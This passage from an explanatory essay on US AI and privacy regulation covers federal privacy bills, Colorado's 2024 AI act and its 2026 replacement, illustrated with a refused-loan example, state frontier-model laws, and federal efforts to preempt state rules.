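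Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticized this at a June 3 hearing. She said companies could keep using data however they pleased if they disclosed it in a policy that few people read, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Two Republicans also had doubts about how the bill handled consent. One of them, Cliff Bentz of Oregon, said he often clicks "yes" without reading.

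*Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank partly funded by tech companies, takes the other side. It argues that strict minimization is costly because it restricts useful data. It also points out that most state privacy laws already use the 2026 standard. That is a fair reply to the charge that the bill is extreme, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the state laws are weak too.

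The bill will be hard to pass. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans have only a slim majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* explains. If Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current term ends, it will expire as APRA did.

Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy compliance services, reported in *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) that the IAPP was tracking 49 federal privacy proposals by September 2026, including three competing comprehensive bills. Only two of the 49 had become law, and both are narrow. The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act limits the sale of mortgage applicants' data. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid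 request.

### Does privacy law have to come first?

Congress can legally regulate AI, TikTok or children's apps without first passing a general privacy statute, and it soon did so with TikTok. On April 24, 2024, twelve days after the podcast, President Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or see it banned. The same package barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act that May, also without a general privacy law in place.

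Hughes may have meant something more practical. Many AI systems use personal data, and a person who thinks an algorithm rejected her loan because of an error needs to see the data before she can dispute the decision. A privacy law would give her the right to see it, whatever technology the bank used. The European Union adopted its privacy law, the GDPR, before its AI Act, which borrows the GDPR's definition of personal data. Others in Washington also thought privacy law should come first. The Future of Privacy Forum had said so in 2023, and the Open Technology Institute's *OTI Welcomes the New Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2024) called such a law necessary for governing AI.

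That argument works best for AI that makes decisions about individuals. It has little to do with the risk that a model will help someone hack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and Biden's reporting rules for powerful models did not depend on privacy law. Even for decisions about individuals, privacy law covers only part of the problem. A hiring tool can be unfair to women even if it uses only the résumés they submitted. The employer needs to know which applicants are women to test for that bias, so a strict limit on data could make testing harder. An AI law can also include its own right for people to see and correct their data.

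When Omer Tene suggested that privacy and AI should mingle less, he was referring to the two professional fields, not the order in which Congress should pass laws. Someone could agree with him that AI needs its own specialists and still want Congress to pass a privacy law first.

The political case for Hughes's claim is better. In 2026 House Republicans needed Democratic support for the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for AI chatbots. The two parties reached a deal in June after adding privacy protections for children and a registry of data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). In September a House subcommittee considered a proposed ban on children's use of social media but instead advanced a requirement for consent to the use of their data, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social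 media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Hughes was right that lawmakers would find it hard to address children's safety without addressing privacy, but they put the privacy rules they needed into the children's bills instead of waiting for a general law.

Congress has not passed a general AI law either, which fits Hughes's claim but does not prove it. Lawmakers disagree about preemption on both subjects, so the same dispute could have blocked both laws. Among the states, Colorado had a privacy law before it passed its AI law, but New York passed its law on powerful models without having a privacy law.

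Passing a privacy law first could even set AI protections back. EPIC argues in *Proposed U.S. Privacy Legislation* that a weak federal law would be worse than none. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the SECURE Data Act would invalidate state laws, including those on civil rights and children's online safety. If he is right, people could lose state protections that apply to AI years before Congress agreed on replacements.

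## Colorado's AI law and the dispute over state regulation

Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law while Congress was still debating APRA. The state House approved it 41 to 22 on May 8, 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it nine days later, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law's main duties never took effect because the legislature delayed them and then, in May 2026, replaced the act with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027.

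### What the 2024 act required

The act's main rules applied to "high-risk" systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined these as systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether a Colorado resident could get a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal help or an essential government service, or on what terms. Risk therefore depended on how a company used the software, so a simple program that scored tenants was high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot that suggested recipes was not. A company could not avoid the rules just by having an employee approve the software's recommendation.

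The act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. A company could test its own system for bias without the test counting as discrimination.

Developers, who build or substantially modify these systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. They had to give their customers documents on each system's training data, known limits and bias testing. If they learned that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

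Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, had the same duty of care. They had to run a risk management program, assess each system at least once a year and report any discrimination they discovered. The program had to specify the "personnel" responsible for finding and reducing risks. This requirement was close to Hughes's argument that rules need people, although the act did not require those people to hold any qualification. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

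Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, with violations counted separately for each affected consumer, according to the National Law Review's *All Eyes on AI* (2024). A company that mishandled loan refusals for 300 consumers could therefore have faced up to $6 million in penalties.

### The NIST framework as a legal defense

Colorado also gave legal weight to the voluntary NIST framework. A deployer's risk program had to be reasonable in light of NIST's guidance or an equivalent, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

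Following the framework could also help a company defend itself, but only if the company discovered the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then fixed it. The company also had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO 42001, or with another recognized framework about as strict as the act. A lender whose own staff found and corrected a bias against older applicants might have qualified for this defense, but probably not if a newspaper had exposed the bias first.

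The defense rewarded companies for looking for problems, but it would have been hard to use because a company had to prove that it complied with guidance that sets no limit on risk. The act referred to the "latest version" of the framework, so if NIST had made the cuts that the Trump administration wanted, the defense would have changed without a vote in Colorado.

### From signing to replacement

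In his signing statement, Polis praised the goal of preventing discrimination but worried that a "patchwork" of state rules would stifle innovation, as Reed Smith's *Colorado's Hesitation in Pioneering A.I. Regulation* recounts. He urged Congress to adopt a "cohesive" national approach that would preempt state laws, according to the National Law Review's *States Shifting Focus on AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Congress did not do so in the almost two years before the act's start date of February 1, 2026.

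Attempts to amend the act in the regular 2025 session failed. That August, legislators postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026, and in October Polis convened a working group to propose changes. The group agreed unanimously on a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court in April 2026, and the United States intervened on its side. Mintz's *Colorado’s Not Finished Regulating AI* reports that the court approved the parties' agreement to pause enforcement. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

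Colorado's governor and businesses had wanted changes to the act for two years, and the working group had finished its proposal the month before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit alone does not explain the replacement. Even the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026.

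### What the new law requires

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet the second condition, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The bill does not cover software that only organizes an applicant's documents for a human reviewer.

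Mintz considers this test broader than the old one, but its summary joins the two parts with "or", while the statute joins them with "and". The old act also covered outputs that were merely capable of changing a decision, so the new test looks narrower on that point. The new law has no general exemption for small deployers, however, which makes it broader in that respect.

Developers must still tell their customers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must notify people, explain decisions that go against them, offer a human review and keep records for three years. But the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the annual assessments. It also removes the defense based on the NIST framework, which companies need less now that they have no duty of care.

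### A refused loan under both laws

Suppose an online lender refuses Ana, who is 63, a $15,000 loan because its software gave her a low score. The lender is not a bank. (The 2024 act treated banks as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules.) The software relied on a record of an unpaid debt owed by another woman with the same name. It also rejects older applicants unusually often, in a way that breaks discrimination law, but nobody at the lender has noticed.

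| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The lender tells Ana directly that it uses AI, and for what purpose | A prominent notice or link near the application is enough |
| After the refusal | She gets the main reasons, the software's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days she gets a plain description of the decision and the software's role. She can ask for the types and sources of data |
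| The mistaken debt | She can correct it | She can get instructions for correcting it, but the lender need not correct the score itself |
| A second look | She can appeal to a person, if technically feasible | A trained person with power to reverse the decision reviews it, if commercially reasonable |
| The bias against older applicants | The lender must take reasonable care, assess the software every year and report discrimination it finds | The lender has no duty under this law to look for bias |

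Ana can deal with the mistaken debt about equally well under either version. Federal law would also help her, because it requires lenders to explain refusals and lets her dispute errors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The 2026 law lets a lender use its federal notice to satisfy Colorado's rules if the notice contains everything Colorado requires. Job applicants gain more from the state law, since employers generally do not otherwise have to explain why they rejected someone.

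Ana cannot, however, detect the bias from a single refusal. The old act would have made the lender look for it. Under the new law she learns that software influenced the decision, but not how it treats people her age. She could still sue for discrimination, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out, but first she would need a reason to suspect it. Federal agencies are also less likely to find it, because in April 2025 President Trump told them to give low priority to cases about policies that look neutral but hurt one group more than another.

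The new law divides fault between the developer and the deployer in suits under Colorado's own discrimination laws. It also voids contracts that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This gives both a reason to test for bias, but only if they expect someone to sue.

Ana cannot sue over a missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. Hughes's point about needing people to apply rules holds for governments too. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra four-tenths of one employee.

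Weiser's department published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise would not bind the attorney general, and it asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

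### Did states need privacy laws first?

Hughes said in April 2024 that Congress could not go much further on AI without a basic privacy law. Colorado's history fits that claim fairly well. The state passed its privacy act in 2021, with Rodriguez as a sponsor, and both AI laws built on it. The 2024 act required deployers to inform people of their existing privacy right to opt out of some automated profiling. The 2026 law uses the privacy act's definition of personal data and its procedure for correcting errors.

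California offers even better support, because it did not need a separate AI law to write its new rules on automated decisions. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, those rules, which also start on January 1, 2027, are regulations under the state's privacy statute. But building on a privacy law can also limit whom the rules cover. California's apply only to businesses that are large enough, or depend enough on personal data, to fall under the privacy statute, while Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

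By contrast, California passed a law on the most powerful "frontier" models in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which center on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

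California had a comprehensive privacy law when it acted. New York did not, and Illinois still had none at the end of 2025, although it had a strong law on fingerprints and face scans. The state evidence therefore supports Hughes on automated decisions about people but not on frontier models.

### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

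Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. The order named Colorado's act, which Trump objected to because its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

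That objection has some merit. If gaps in a person's work history predict missed loan payments but are more common among women, a lender that ignores them to narrow the difference in approvals between men and women may make less accurate predictions. But the Colorado act banned only discrimination that was already unlawful, and lenders face the same problem when they use human judgment or a paper form.

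A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges. The federal government's clearest success so far is the pause in Colorado. The parties agreed to that pause, so the judge did not have to decide whether the act was constitutional. In August 2026 the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view without making the government a party to the case.

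The administration kept targeting Colorado's act after the state repealed it. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal on state AI laws still mentioned the act that summer.

Congress has moved away from preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December there were three major proposals on frontier AI, including one from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

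Three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause. Congress has not passed any of the three.

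### One national rule or many state ones

Hughes has made no known public comment on state AI laws. His closest remark is his 2003 complaint about clashing state spam laws, which he asked Congress to replace with a federal standard. The same reasoning would favor a national AI law, but the 2025 ban would have suspended state laws without providing one.

A national rule is attractive for employers that hire in several states. California's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person is properly involved, such as a recruiter who reads a program's score, weighs it against the résumé and can overrule it. Colorado's law still applies if the score affects the outcome. The employer can obey both states, but it has to pay someone to work out the difference, and then do the same for the next state. At least 550 AI bills appeared in 45 states and Puerto Rico in 2025, according to Kiowa County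 Press' *California v. Colorado*. Large companies can afford to track them much more easily than small ones.

National rules make even more sense for frontier models. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere at once, so one state's requirements can affect the whole country, including people who cannot vote in that state. Unlike the states, the federal government also has classified information about hacking and weapons.

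The best argument for state action is that Congress has had years to write these rules and has not done so. Overriding state laws without replacing them would leave people like Ana less protected. The three proposals in Congress would not help her, because they deal with advanced models rather than ordinary loan software.

States can also correct their mistakes. Colorado rewrote its 2024 act before the main duties took effect. As a result, nobody knows whether the original act would have reduced discrimination or driven businesses away, and both supporters and opponents of state regulation are relying on predictions. The new law will provide some evidence, because from January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how often companies failed to fix violations in time.
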